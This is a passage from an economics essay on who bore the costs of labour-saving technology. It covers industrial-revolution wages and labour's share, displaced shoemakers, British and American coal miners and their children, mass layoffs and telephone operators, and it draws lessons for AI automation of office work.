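Part of this disagreement comes from how each of them adjusts wages for prices. Suppose a factory weaver earns 100 pence a week and produces cloth worth 200 pence, so labour's share is half. Ten years later the weaver produces twice as much cloth, but the price of cloth has halved, while the wage and the price of bread are unchanged. The cloth still sells for 200 pence and the weaver still gets half of that, so the gain went to people who bought cloth, many of whom lived abroad. Comparing the doubled output with the amount of bread the wage buys can make it look as if the employer took the whole gain.

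Measuring labour's share requires adjusting wages and output with the same prices. Allen adjusted wages by the cost of living because there was no annual price index for everything Britain produced when he wrote. Crafts used a newer index that covers all output, including the cotton goods whose prices were falling fast. Redoing Crafts's calculation with the cost of living shows how much the choice of index affects the estimate of labour's share.

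| Labour's share of national income | Allen | Crafts's data with the cost of living | Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 55.9% | 59.0% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 54.8% | 60.2% |

The price index accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two in 1840, but only about a third in 1820 and 1860. Most of the rest probably comes from Allen's older output figures, in which output per worker grows twice as fast between 1800 and 1830 as in the newer figures.

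Allen had also calculated the shares in money terms, which avoids the problem of price indices, and found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But his later estimates, which Crafts cites, put it at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. These come from social tables, which list how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. A large fall in labour's share is therefore doubtful. Profits did grow as a share of national income, but mostly at the expense of landlords, whose rents fell from 22 percent of national income in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860.

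Workers' standard of living depends on the cost of living, whichever index is right for measuring their share. Crafts's correction makes the factory owners' share look smaller, but it does not change how much workers could buy with their wages.

### Higher estimates of workers' pay

The 12 percent rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 is the economic historian Charles Feinstein's estimate. Crafts cites two much higher estimates, 35 percent from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf and 46.5 percent from Gregory Clark. Output per worker rose by about 38 percent over the same years, so on Clark's figures wages grew faster than output per worker.

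Clark and Feinstein differ mainly in their price indices. Allen combined what he considered the best parts of both and got a rise of 18 percent, much closer to Feinstein's figure than to Clark's. He adds that even in Clark's series wages stopped rising for a time, though less income shifted away from workers.

The estimate in *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) differs for another reason. Most wage series multiply a labourer's day wage by an assumed 250 days of work a year. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments to people hired by the year and added the value of their board and lodging. By comparing annual pay with day rates, they infer that the working year lengthened from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to over 300 during the industrial revolution. This inference assumes that workers could move freely between daily and yearly hiring, so that both paid about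 the same over a year.

If the working year grew longer, part of the rise in income was payment for more work. A labourer who goes from 250 to 300 working days a year at the same daily wage earns 20 percent more but has 50 fewer days off.

The national average combines significant real wage growth in the north of England with stagnation in the south, according to *The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020). Many southern villages had also lost both spinning and threshing work.

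Some families moved up. Crafts reports that the lower middle class grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846, which he links to the spread of new tasks. If he is right, new tasks were spreading decades before 1850, the date Acemoglu and Johnson give, though they went mostly to people who were not weavers.

### Population growth and slow productivity growth

The population of England grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, argue that this growth held wages down, and they contrast their explanation with the common idea that capital took most of the gains. In the simplest version of their model, the real wage is

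W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where *A* is productivity, *Z* is the amount of land, *L* is the number of workers and α measures how strongly extra workers depress the wage. Land is fixed, so each additional worker has less of it to work with and adds less to output. If α is one half, doubling the number of workers cuts the wage by about 30 percent unless productivity rises. In the full model, which includes capital, α falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860, because steam engines burning coal made production less dependent on land. A growing population therefore did less and less damage to wages.

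Crafts and Mills estimate how much population growth held down wages. The population was growing because people were marrying earlier and fewer were dying of epidemic disease. Without these changes, real wages in their model grow by 1.15 percent a year between 1780 and 1840, compared with an actual 0.15 percent. Over sixty years, pay would have doubled instead of rising by about 9 percent. They also find that before 1760 the population could grow by only 0.4 percent a year without wages falling, whereas the industrialising economy could absorb growth of 1.5 percent. On these figures, industrialisation saved most workers from a steep fall in pay.

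Crafts and Mills call their simulations reference scenarios rather than confident predictions, since a larger population may have changed the pace of invention. It is also unclear how far population growth was independent of industrialisation. Crafts and Mills treat it largely as a shock from outside the economy, but Bouscasse and colleagues can explain most of the growth after 1740 by rising incomes, once they allow for longer working years. If they are right, industrialisation helped cause the population growth that held wages down.

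Population plays a similar role in Allen's model. When he removes population growth, wages keep up with output and the pause disappears. But the British population grew just as fast after 1860, and wages rose anyway. Allen concludes that the pause required both a growing population and a burst of new technology, and that it ended when investment caught up.

Crafts gives more weight to the small early effect of the famous inventions. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers. Steam power raised output per worker by about 0.02 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution didn't reach 0.41 percent a year until the period from 1850 to 1870, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine.

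### What the explanations imply for AI

If population growth caused the stagnation, that episode gives little reason to expect the same from AI, because no rich country's workforce is about to triple. But in Allen's model, technology that lets each worker do the work of several has the same effect as a larger population, because it leaves less capital for each unit of effective labour. AI systems that do office work could crowd the labour market in a similar way, which is close to Korinek's worry that labour will stop being scarce.

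If slow productivity growth held back pay during early industrialization, the average worker's prospects depend on how much AI adds to output. A large and rapid increase could raise average pay much sooner than steam did. If output rises only a little, the result would resemble the decades before 1830, when some trades were ruined and the rest of the country gained little.

Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical example of rapid labour-saving technology that badly hurt labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". This removes the best-known precedent for the fear that AI will enrich owners at the expense of workers in general. But it is not evidence that the fear is wrong, because automation in Britain before 1830 was slower than people now expect it to be.

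These explanations also do not account for the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Rapid population growth affected all wage earners, but the weavers' pay fell by more than two-thirds while average pay rose slightly. Crafts himself calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers devastating.

### When living standards rose

Later generations gained a great deal. In Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. They then grew by 0.86 percent a year until 1860 and by 1.61 percent a year from 1860 to 1900. At the later rate, real wages double in about 43 years.

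Health improved later than pay. Life expectancy at birth in England was roughly 36 years in the 1780s and about 40 by the 1830s, and it stayed there for a generation. In Manchester around 1840 it was only about 25. National life expectancy began a sustained rise in about the 1870s and was about 50 by the first decade of the twentieth century. Clean water and sewers contributed greatly to this rise, so machines were not responsible for all of it, though a richer country could more easily pay for water and sewer systems.

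Height reflects how well children eat and how often they are ill. Most studies find that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born around 1820, although the records mainly cover soldiers and convicts, who may not have been typical. British men born in the early 1870s grew to about 167 centimetres on average, and those born a century later to about 177.

How long workers waited to gain depends on the measure. The waits given here assume that the machine age began in 1770 and that a working lifetime lasted forty years. On Feinstein's figures, average wages began their steady rise in the mid to late 1830s, after more than one and a half working lifetimes. Cotton factory workers, whose pay hardly improved before 1850, waited two. The lasting rise in life expectancy came after about two and a half. Clark's series gives a much shorter wait, since it starts to climb in about 1800, within a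 single working lifetime.

Feinstein thought almost a century passed before most of the working class got any economic benefit from the industrial revolution. Crafts and Mills doubt he would have written this if he had considered how far population growth would have pushed wages down without the industrial revolution. Their point is fair, but avoiding a fall in wages is different from a gain, and few people at the time can have felt it as one. A weaver who was thirty in 1820 was in his late forties when average wages began to rise and sixty when factory pay did.

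### The children of displaced craft workers

Later generations were generally better off by 1900, but the weavers' grandchildren may have gained less than most. The British evidence is thin. The census first recorded the whole population by name in 1841, when most people who had lost work to the spinning machines were old or dead. No linked-census study appears to follow the children of hand spinners or handloom weavers. Other records go further back. Henderson and Kaiser's *The political economy of skills, occupational entitlements, and social mobility* traces men in Coventry from about 1790 to 1850, but it examines the effect of institutional reforms rather than machines.

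Evidence on Victorian families in general suggests that a loss could last for generations. Zhu, in *Like Father Like Son?*, linked fathers and sons in the censuses from 1851 to 1911 and found that sons inherited 60 to 70 percent of their father's advantage or disadvantage in occupational status. Earlier estimates of about 40 percent were too low because they relied on poor measurements of the father's status. If a weaver's losses passed down at the same rate, a family 30 percent below the average would be about 20 percent below it in the next generation and 13 percent below in the one after. This is only a rough guide, since a sudden loss may fade faster than a long-held status. A grandson 13 percent below the average of 1900 was still far better off than the weaver had been.

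The most direct evidence comes from American shoemakers. The United States had more than 130,000 of them in 1860, about 2 percent of all workers. The next year manufacturers began to use the McKay stitcher, which let a less skilled worker sew soles sixty times as fast as a traditional shoemaker. Its owner, Gordon McKay, licensed it in only a few counties, and by 1870 about 700 machines were running in 15 counties. Railways carried the cheap shoes to the rest of the country, so shoemakers in places with good rail connections faced far more competition than those in remote ones.

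Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, used linked census records to make use of this difference. He compared shoemakers with other craftsmen in the same counties and found that the shoemakers did worse where competition from the machine was stronger. Where it was strongest, shoemakers reported about 15 percent less property in 1870, a difference worth 1.3 years of pay.

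The shoemakers' children were worse off too. Those from the places with the most competition were in occupations that paid up to 7.6 percent less in 1880 and 1900. They were also less likely to be full-time students in 1880, even in counties without the machine, where they could not have left school for jobs in new shoe factories. Cockriel thinks their fathers' falling income was part of the reason. In 1900, nearly forty years after the machine came into use, shoemakers' children in the counties that had it were slightly less likely to own a home.

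Cockriel converts these losses into years of pay with a model that estimates an occupation's value from how many people leave it. Where competition was strongest, fathers lost about 2.2 years of pay. His two figures for their children imply a loss of either 1.9 or 2.5 years, about as much as their fathers lost. Shoemakers in these places were already leaving the trade somewhat faster in the 1850s, before the machine existed, so the machine may not have caused all of the difference.

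The machine also helped some families. In 1860, the typical young person entering the shoe industry had a father with 40 percent more property than other fathers. By 1880, the typical entrant's father had 50 percent less. The factories had opened the industry to the children of poorer and less literate parents, while the shoemakers' own children often worked in the industry for a time but mostly moved on to other low-paid jobs. A study that averaged these two groups together could find little harm to the next generation.

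English bootmaking mechanised more gently and gained nearly as many jobs as it lost. Existing bootmakers rarely lost their work, according to the abstract of Vipond's study in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), because firms adopted the machines slowly and people kept buying handmade boots. The craft shrank as young men stopped entering it. Vipond found that bootmakers did not move into the new jobs, but most of them had no need to. Her job counts do not show how their sons fared in other work.

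The two cases suggest that the speed of adoption strongly affects who is harmed. In America the machine came into wide use within a decade and hurt both generations, while in England it spread more slowly and most bootmakers could finish their careers.

### Whether the winners could have compensated the losers

Economists have a standard test for a change that helps some people and hurts others, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay them anything. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws. Repeal hurt landlords and made bread cheaper for everyone else.

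Suppose cheap cloth saves a thousand families £1 a year each and costs twenty weavers £30 a year each. The families gain £1,000 and the weavers lose £600, so the change passes the test by £400. If the families don't compensate the weavers, the families are slightly better off and the weavers have lost more than half of what they earned in 1806. The test counts every pound equally, although £30 means far more to a weaver than £1 does to a family.

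Defenders of the test reply that an economy goes through thousands of such changes, so someone who loses from one will gain from many others, and that a country that insisted on compensation every time might never change anything. This defence is reasonable when losses are small and fall on different people each time. It fails for a forty-year-old weaver who lost their only trade, because the savings from cheaper shirts were too small to make up for that loss.

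Even a much faster machine may not benefit the winners enough for them to compensate the losers. The McKay stitcher sewed sixty times as fast as a craftsman, but Cockriel puts the total loss to American shoemakers at $39 million and the loss to their children at $27 million. Together, these losses are about as large as his rough estimate of what the machine saved in production costs. On those numbers, the winners could have compensated the shoemakers' families only by handing over nearly all their gains. The comparison leaves out the benefit to the poorer families who got factory jobs, so it probably makes the machine look worse than it was.

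Compensation is even harder across generations. Most of the gains from industrialisation went to people born after the weavers lost their living, and they could not send money back. A weaver might have taken comfort in the thought of richer grandchildren, but that did not help him pay his rent in 1820, and the people who grew rich were not especially likely to be his grandchildren. Adding their gains to his losses and calling the total positive treats them as if they were one person.

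A government can share some of the later gain with displaced workers by borrowing to pay them now and leaving later, richer taxpayers to pay the interest. The method was familiar in 1820, because Britain had just borrowed enormous sums to fight Napoleon. At 4 percent interest, a payment of £10 to a weaver that year would have cost later taxpayers 8 shillings a year, and by 1900 their average real pay was more than twice its 1840 level.

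## What happened to coal miners, their towns and their children

The British miners who lost their jobs in the 1980s had the vote, a strong union and a welfare state, all of which the handloom weavers of 1820 lacked. Even so, Rud and colleagues know of no study of displaced workers that found larger earnings losses than those of the miners. Their experience shows how badly displacement can go in a rich country, although automation was only one reason their jobs disappeared.

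### Why coal jobs disappeared

In the United States, machines were the main cause of job losses in coal mining in the 1950s. Soft-coal mines employed more than 400,000 people in 1950 and about 170,000 in 1960, while their output fell by only about a fifth. If output per miner had stayed the same, that fall would have eliminated about 80,000 jobs, a third of those lost. The other two-thirds went because companies brought in machines to cut and load coal and dug more from the surface. Railways were switching to diesel and homes to oil and gas, so cheaper mining did not attract enough new buyers to save the jobs. WITF's *My friends were lied to* (2020) names automation, along with coal's more recent obsolescence, as a cause of the long decline in Appalachia.

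British coal lost much of its market while the government was still subsidising it. The state took over about 1,400 mines with 695,000 workers in 1947, and coal still supplied 73 percent of the energy Britain used in 1960. *Fickle Fossils* (Fritzsche and Wolf, 2025) dates the turning point for Europe's coal regions to the early 1960s, when an "oil invasion" turned local coal from an advantage into a handicap. By 1981 the British industry employed fewer than 240,000 people, so about two-thirds of the 1947 jobs had gone before the strike of 1984–85.

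The government then ended its support for the remaining mines. A third of them closed in 1985 and 1986, and only 26 of more than 200 were still working by 1994. Ministers called the closed pits uneconomic, but whether closing them saved money depended on whether the miners found other work. The economist Andrew Glyn calculated in 1985 that laying off 20,000 miners saved £275 million but cost £480 million in lost tax and unemployment benefit, according to Tribune's *Turning the lights back on deindustrialisation* (2024). Tribune is a left-wing magazine that takes a side in this argument, and the cost Glyn calculated would fall as miners found work. If it fell in proportion, the state would come out ahead once 43 percent of them had jobs as good as their old ones, but few miners found such jobs.

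After 2011, American power stations, the coal industry's main customers, switched from coal to natural gas. Colmer and colleagues cite an estimate that the falling price of gas relative to coal explains 92 percent of the drop in coal production between 2008 and 2016, and environmental regulation another 6 percent. Fracking had made gas cheap, so a new technology displaced these miners, though it did not do their work. The 1950s are a closer parallel to office automation, but the detailed studies of individual miners cover the British closures and the American slump after 2011.

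### What British miners lost

Rud and colleagues used a government survey that follows 1 percent of employees from job to job by their National Insurance numbers. The 2,152 miners were aged 25 to 55, worked full-time and left mining for good between 1979 and 1995. Rud and colleagues matched them with manufacturing workers, also taking account of hours and union bargaining. The match was close. Shortly before the job losses, the miners earned an average of £355 a week in 2000 prices, and the manufacturing workers earned £353.

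Many miners disappeared from the survey after leaving the pit, and the size of the estimated loss depends on what one assumes about them.

| Who and what is counted | Fall in the first year | Fall after 15 years | Loss in years of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years in which a miner had recorded pay | 40% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Miners with recorded pay again within four years, with gaps counted as zero | 80% | 10–20% | 4.0 |
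| All miners, with gaps counted as zero | 90% | 30% | 6.0 |

The top row leaves out unemployment. Miners who found new jobs worked about as many hours as before but earned much less per hour. Even in the bottom row, lower pay accounts for nearly two-thirds of the loss and lack of work for the rest. The highest estimate is about £100,000 per miner in 2000 prices.

Counting every gap in earnings as zero probably overstates the loss. The survey covers only people whose employers deduct tax from their wages, so a former miner who became a self-employed taxi driver counts as earning nothing. Other research on British workers has found that leaving out the self-employed makes little difference, but Rud and colleagues cannot confirm that for miners. Four years of pay is the safer estimate, though it excludes the men who lost the most because they never worked again. All three estimates also exclude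 benefits and redundancy payments, so miners' incomes fell by less than their earnings.

Choosing a comparison group is harder. The best one would be similar miners whose pits stayed open, but almost no pits did, so displaced miners are compared with factory workers on similar pay. Manufacturing was shedding workers too, so this comparison shows a smaller loss than one with people in secure jobs would. Mining's higher pay biases the comparison the other way. Rud and colleagues estimate that a worker who moved into mining before 1984 earned 5 to 10 percent more than the same worker did elsewhere. A factory worker who earned as much as a miner may therefore have been more productive, with better prospects whatever happened to coal, which would make the miners' loss look too large.

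To check this, Rud and colleagues repeated the analysis, comparing the miners with metal smelters, who also earned a premium, needed specialised skills and often worked near coalfields. The miners' losses were, if anything, slightly larger than in the first comparison, so a poor match is unlikely to explain the result.

The premium helps explain why pay never caught up. Anyone who left mining lost it, and that loss could account for a quarter to a half of the 20 percent gap that remained after fifteen years. Some of the premium may have been compensation for dangerous work, in which case miners who left were worse off by less than the pay they lost, because they also escaped the danger.

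### What American miners lost

Colmer and colleagues used tax records to follow about 29,500 people who worked full-time in coal every year from 2007 to 2011. Of these miners, 7 percent had a college degree, compared with 38 percent of the 123,000 other full-time workers in the study. Yet the miners earned an average of $92,000 in 2011 (in 2019 dollars), about $16,000 more than the other workers and more than most other employers would have paid them.

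Between 2012 and 2019, the American miners worked about a third of a year less than otherwise similar people and earned 17 percent less in the years when they worked. In total, they lost 1.6 years of pay, roughly three-quarters of it because of the lower earnings while working. The loss was still growing at a steady rate when the data ended. At that rate, it would reach three years of pay after fifteen years, before discounting. That is not far below the lowest British estimate, even though the American average includes miners who kept their jobs.

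Miners who stayed in the industry earned 12 to 16 percent less a year than the comparison group. In years when miners worked in other industries, they earned about 30 percent less. Even the few who moved to other well-paid industries earned less, perhaps because they started in junior jobs.

Moving away did not help much either. Colmer and colleagues found little sign that people who moved recovered their old pay, even though most of the lost earnings came from years when people had left coal but still lived in the same area. People choose whether to move, so this does not prove that moving would fail for everyone, but it suggests that a shortage of local jobs was only part of the problem.

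Leaving a job outside coal usually costs workers less. In the same records, people who left other employers earned about $8,500 less the next year, on average, and caught up within five years. Allowing for lasting differences between workers, people who left coal earned nearly $20,000 less the next year and were still about $7,000 behind after five. These figures include people who left by choice, and Colmer and colleagues found larger losses when they looked at mass layoffs.

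Most of the comparison group had never mined coal, so some other problem in mining regions could have affected the result. Colmer and colleagues therefore also compared long-serving miners with people who had spent less time in the industry, and reached the same conclusion. German evidence is similar. Haywood, Janser and Koch (2024), in *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization*, find that unemployment accounts for only a small part of coal workers' lifetime losses from losing a job, and that differences in wages matter more.

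### Hidden unemployment

American miners also drew significantly more in federal disability payments than comparable workers. The same thing had happened on a larger scale in Britain, as Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill documented in the 1990s. Unemployment in the coalfields rose when the pits closed and later fell, but many of the men had moved onto sickness benefits or retired early instead of finding jobs. Researchers call this hidden unemployment, because the unemployment rate includes only people who are looking for work.

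Suppose a town has 1,000 men of working age, of whom 850 have jobs, 50 are looking for work and 100 are doing neither. The pit closes and 300 men lose their jobs. A few years later, half of the 300 have found other work and half are on sickness benefit. The unemployment rate has risen only from 5.6 to 6.7 percent, but the share of men with jobs has fallen from 85 to 70 percent.

According to research that Rud and colleagues cite, only about 30 percent of people who were miners in 1981 had a job in 1991, compared with an average of 50 percent. About half said they were permanently sick or had retired early.

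Most of the former miners who claimed sickness benefits may really have been ill. A man with a bad back or damaged lungs may keep working while a mine pays him well, but once it closes he has to compete with healthier men for worse jobs. The benefit system also gave these men a reason to claim for sickness rather than unemployment. Economics Observatory's *How has deindustrialisation affected living standards in the UK* explains that Britain can treat people with health-related claims more generously than the unemployed, and can penalise claimants who try to return to work.

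Women also lost jobs because of the closures, although few had worked in the pits. Former miners took factory work that women had been doing, probably because the number of men looking for work had pushed down men's wages. But people in the coalfields recall some gains from these years, including more equal roles for men and women.

The shortage of work has outlasted the miners' careers. *State of the Coalfields 2024* (2024) counts 57 jobs for every 100 working-age residents of the former coalfields, compared with 73 nationally and 88 in the main regional cities. About 350,000 more people commute out of these areas than into them. Full-time workers who live there earn 6 to 7 percent less an hour than full-time workers nationally, a smaller difference than the one in how many people have no job.

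Amanda Stiebris, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, reports that employment and pay in American coal towns kept falling well into the 2000s after the coal bust of the 1980s. Employment rates improved in the 2010s, but partly because younger and better-educated people left to find work elsewhere. The populations of the worst-hit places are now older, sicker and poorer than average.

Kraynak estimates in *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country* that the fall in power stations' demand for coal between 2007 and 2017 cost residents of mining areas about $0.85 billion. Fewer people moved in, homes lost value and local spending on schools fell. The loss was serious because so few people bore it. Spread over the whole country, it would have been less than $3 a person.

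### Deaths from drink, drugs and suicide

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton showed that death rates had been rising among middle-aged white Americans without degrees, mainly because of suicide, drug overdoses and alcohol. They called these "deaths of despair". Eurwen Williams and Christopher Saville looked for the same pattern in the 7,264 areas that make up England and Wales. In *Close a pit, kill a community* (2026), they grouped the areas by whether they had ever had a coal mine and, if so, when the last one closed, then compared the groups' deaths from 2015 to 2023.

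Deaths from alcohol were 27 to 52 percent more common in former mining areas than in places with no mining history, deaths from drug poisoning were 23 to 53 percent more common, and suicides were 7 to 19 percent more common, according to Saville's *Why deaths of despair are higher in former coal mining communities* (2026). When Williams and Saville allowed for how deprived each area was, the gaps narrowed but did not close. For suicide, a gap remained mainly where pits had closed since 1980. Saville concludes that poverty alone cannot explain the pattern.

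The closures helped make these areas poor, so adjusting for deprivation may hide part of the harm the closures did. But all the deaths are recent, so they cannot show whether rates rose after the pits closed. Rates were high even where mining had ended more than fifty years earlier. Lasting damage to the towns could explain that, as could drinking habits or poor health from when the pits were open. The suicide figures are the best evidence that job loss itself mattered, because they are highest where people lost mining jobs within living memory.

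### The lives that closure saved

Mining also killed people, and its end removed that danger. Inhaling coal dust causes pneumoconiosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It killed 403 of 9,033 American miners followed from 1969 to 2007, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis on international studies of prevalence*.

In *The health legacy of coal mining* (2024), Matthew Shaikh tried to separate the effect of mining on health from the effect of poverty. He paired mining districts in England and Wales with socially and economically similar districts that had no mines. In 1981 the mining districts had 122.6 more deaths a year per 100,000 men and 66.5 more per 100,000 women. By 2019 the gap had shrunk by 91 percent for men, to about 11 deaths, and by 70 percent for women, to about 20. It narrowed fastest in the 1990s, just after most of the pits had shut.

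Work underground cannot explain all of this, because few women did it, yet their excess in 1981 was more than half as large as the men's. Earlier, Stocks found in *On the Death Rates from Cancer of the Stomach and Respiratory Diseases* that between 1949 and 1953 miners died of bronchitis at a rate 35 percent above the average for men, and their wives at a rate 75 percent above the average for married women. Smoke, bad housing or infection presumably harmed whole families, and some of those conditions improved for reasons unrelated to the closures.

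Shaikh's result is compatible with the high rates of death from drink and drugs. He compared mining districts with equally deprived ones, so his estimate leaves out any deaths that the closures caused by making a district poorer. It also covers deaths from every cause, most of which have nothing to do with despair. Together, the two studies suggest that the harm from mining faded over about thirty years, while some of the harm from losing it remained. Eos' *As the coal industry fades, life expectancies in coal country shift* describes similar benefits and harms in Appalachia. Closing an insurance office would also leave workers without pay, but it would save hardly any lives.

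### Children who grew up near closing pits

Miners' children no longer had to go underground, but many still suffered from the closures. In *The Death of King Coal and the Scars of Deindustrialization*, Brey and Rueda (2024) used two surveys that have followed people born in 1958 and 1970 through their lives. They compared children who lived where pits closed with children who lived elsewhere. They checked that the two groups had been about as healthy at birth and had been doing equally well before the closures, so the study is much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of death rates decades later.

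The children who grew up in the most exposed areas became shorter adults and were more often underweight or overweight. They had worse physical and mental health throughout their lives. They grew up in poorer families and accumulated less wealth themselves. Their own children also appear to have been born in poorer health.

The harm began before the closures that followed the strike. People born in 1958 were already 26 in 1984, so the closures they lived through as children happened in the 1960s and early 1970s, when national unemployment was far lower. Brey and Rueda measured exposure by where a child lived, so their results cover the children of shopkeepers and bus drivers as well as miners' children. A parent's lost wage is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. Shops also lost customers, and councils had less to spend on schools.

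Few families moved away, and those who did were usually better off and better educated to begin with. Even so, Brey and Rueda find that moving only partly protected children from the damage.

Schooling is a partial exception. As mining shrank, the share of men in mining areas with more than the minimum compulsory education rose relative to other places. Well-paid pit jobs had probably tempted earlier generations of boys to leave school as soon as they could. But Europe's former coalfields still lag far behind other regions in university completion, and a degree now matters more for pay than an extra year at school.

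### Why the losses were so large

Part of the explanation is that a whole industry collapsed. Someone whose employer fails can often do the same job for a competitor, but a displaced British miner had almost no other pit to go to. The American figures suggest that this made the losses larger, since miners who went to work outside the industry lost about twice as large a share of their annual pay as those who stayed in it.

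Miners' skills were worth little outside coal. Rud and colleagues suspect that this explains much of their lasting loss of earnings, but they cannot separate its effect from that of losing union wages or extra pay for danger. Whichever the cause, a miner of forty could not expect another employer to match his old wage. Fritzsche and Wolf find that slower growth in education and skills fully accounts for the disadvantage that Europe's coal regions still have today.

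Coal jobs were also unusually concentrated in particular places. In the English coalfields, the mining jobs lost between 1984 and 1997 amounted to a quarter of all male employment. In the American county at the 99th percentile for dependence on coal, 361 of every 1,000 workers were miners in 2011, compared with 143 construction workers per 1,000 in the county at the same percentile for construction. When so many people in one place lose their jobs together, they compete for the same few vacancies and spend less at local shops.

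Concentration is a good explanation for what happened to the towns and the children, and for why so many men never worked again. It is a weaker explanation for the low pay of those who found work, since American miners who moved away did not recover either. For them, losing a well-paid trade probably mattered more than the lack of jobs nearby.

British dockworkers did much better than coal miners, although they also had specialised skills and worked in a limited number of places. From the 1960s, shipping containers eliminated most of the work of loading and unloading by hand. Yet research cited by Economics Observatory found no lasting effect on the dockers' employment, sick leave or mortality. Their unions had won long-lasting guarantees against redundancy, and the dockers did not fare worse after the government abolished these in 1989. Many ports were also in large cities with other employers,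 so the guarantees may not be the only reason the dockers did better. But the guarantees gave them years to adjust, whereas a third of Britain's coal mines closed within two years.

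## Whether displaced knowledge workers would fare like miners

Besides time to adjust, a displaced worker's losses depend on whether other employers want their skills, how many of those employers are nearby, how old the worker is, how much they have saved and whether their whole occupation is shrinking. British miners were badly placed on most of these counts. Office workers are better placed on several, but their whole occupations may shrink too.

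### What people lose after ordinary layoffs

Most of what economists know about job loss comes from mass layoffs, in which a firm lays off much of its staff at once. Later studies followed the model of a 1993 paper by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan on long-serving workers in Pennsylvania. Five years or more after losing their jobs, these workers still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. In 2010 Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek found a smaller lasting loss of up to about 15 percent in Connecticut. The deep slump in Pennsylvania's heavy industry in the early 1980s probably explains part of the difference.

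Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that men with at least three years in the job lost about 1.7 years of pay after an ordinary mass layoff. The loss was 1.4 years of pay if the layoff came when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if unemployment was above 8 percent. The British miners' loss of four to six years is far above this range.

If the same pattern holds for AI, the total harm would rise faster than the number of people displaced. For example, if AI displaced twice as many people and higher unemployment doubled each person's loss, the total loss would be four times as large.

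Lower pay in later jobs usually accounts for most of a displaced worker's lost earnings, so finding a job quickly does not keep the loss small if the new job pays less. Suppose a 45-year-old is out of work for six months and then earns 15 percent less until retiring at 65. The loss is about 3.4 years of pay before discounting, and only a seventh of it comes from the six months without work.

### Who recovers and who does not

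*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews research on what affects how much displaced workers lose. Displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44, and Couch and Placzek found that older workers lost more than twice as much of their earnings as younger ones. In Sweden, displaced workers in thinly populated areas lost substantially more than those in densely populated areas.

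Savings let people search for longer and keep up their spending, but they help less with later pay. One study found that severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches but did not significantly raise wages. Later pay depends more on the kind of job people move to. Workers who moved to jobs requiring more skill caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to jobs requiring less skill never did.

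Studies disagree on whether education protects displaced workers. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school. The Swedish research found smaller losses among the better educated. Even after losing 20 percent, a graduate may still earn more than the less educated worker did before being displaced. Larger percentage losses for graduates are plausible, because high pay often rewards knowledge of one firm or trade that loses its value when the job ends. Miners lost their wage premium in much the same way.

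A displaced worker may also find that their old occupation has changed. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017, and found that earnings fell most for workers displaced from occupations where those requirements had grown fastest. In an online summary of the same title, they attribute this result to people who left their old occupation. A bookkeeper who has used the same program for fifteen years may find after a layoff that every new bookkeeping job requires a different one, and become a receptionist instead.

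If employers start to require skill with AI systems, a layoff could hurt office workers more than it would have before, even if AI didn't cause it.

### Dial telephones, one city at a time

Telephone operators are the best historical case of displaced office workers whom researchers can track individually. In 1920 they made up about 4 percent of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women who worked. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so many more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14 percent of white women born in America around 1900 were operators at some point.

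AT&T's regional companies spent two or three years preparing each exchange for dial service. Engineers then made the switch in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the manual switchboard and connecting the machines. AT&T's engineers expected the machines to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent.

Similar towns got dial service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in December 1924, but Lowell, a mill town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. The 1930 census therefore recorded Lawrence after the change and Lowell before it. Suppose that between 1920 and 1930 operators' share of young women's jobs fell from 3 to 1 percent in Lawrence and rose from 3 to 3.2 percent in Lowell. Without dial service, Lawrence's share would presumably have risen to 3.2 percent too, so dial service reduced it by 2.2 percentage points. Feigenbaum and Gross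 made this kind of comparison across 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which got dial service by 1940. They used company records and local newspapers to date each city's change to dial.

The method would be misleading if AT&T had chosen to automate switching in cities where women could easily find other work. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's size explained far more about when its switching was automated than any other factor, because manual switching became unmanageable as the number of possible connections grew. They adjusted for size and expected job growth, and checked that women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the change. These checks make the comparison convincing, though they cannot rule out every hidden difference.

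### What happened to the operators

Following women from one census to the next is hard because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to trace more than 27,000 telephone operators over ten years. They compared most of these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, then checked whether the gap between the two groups differed in cities that had switched to dial.

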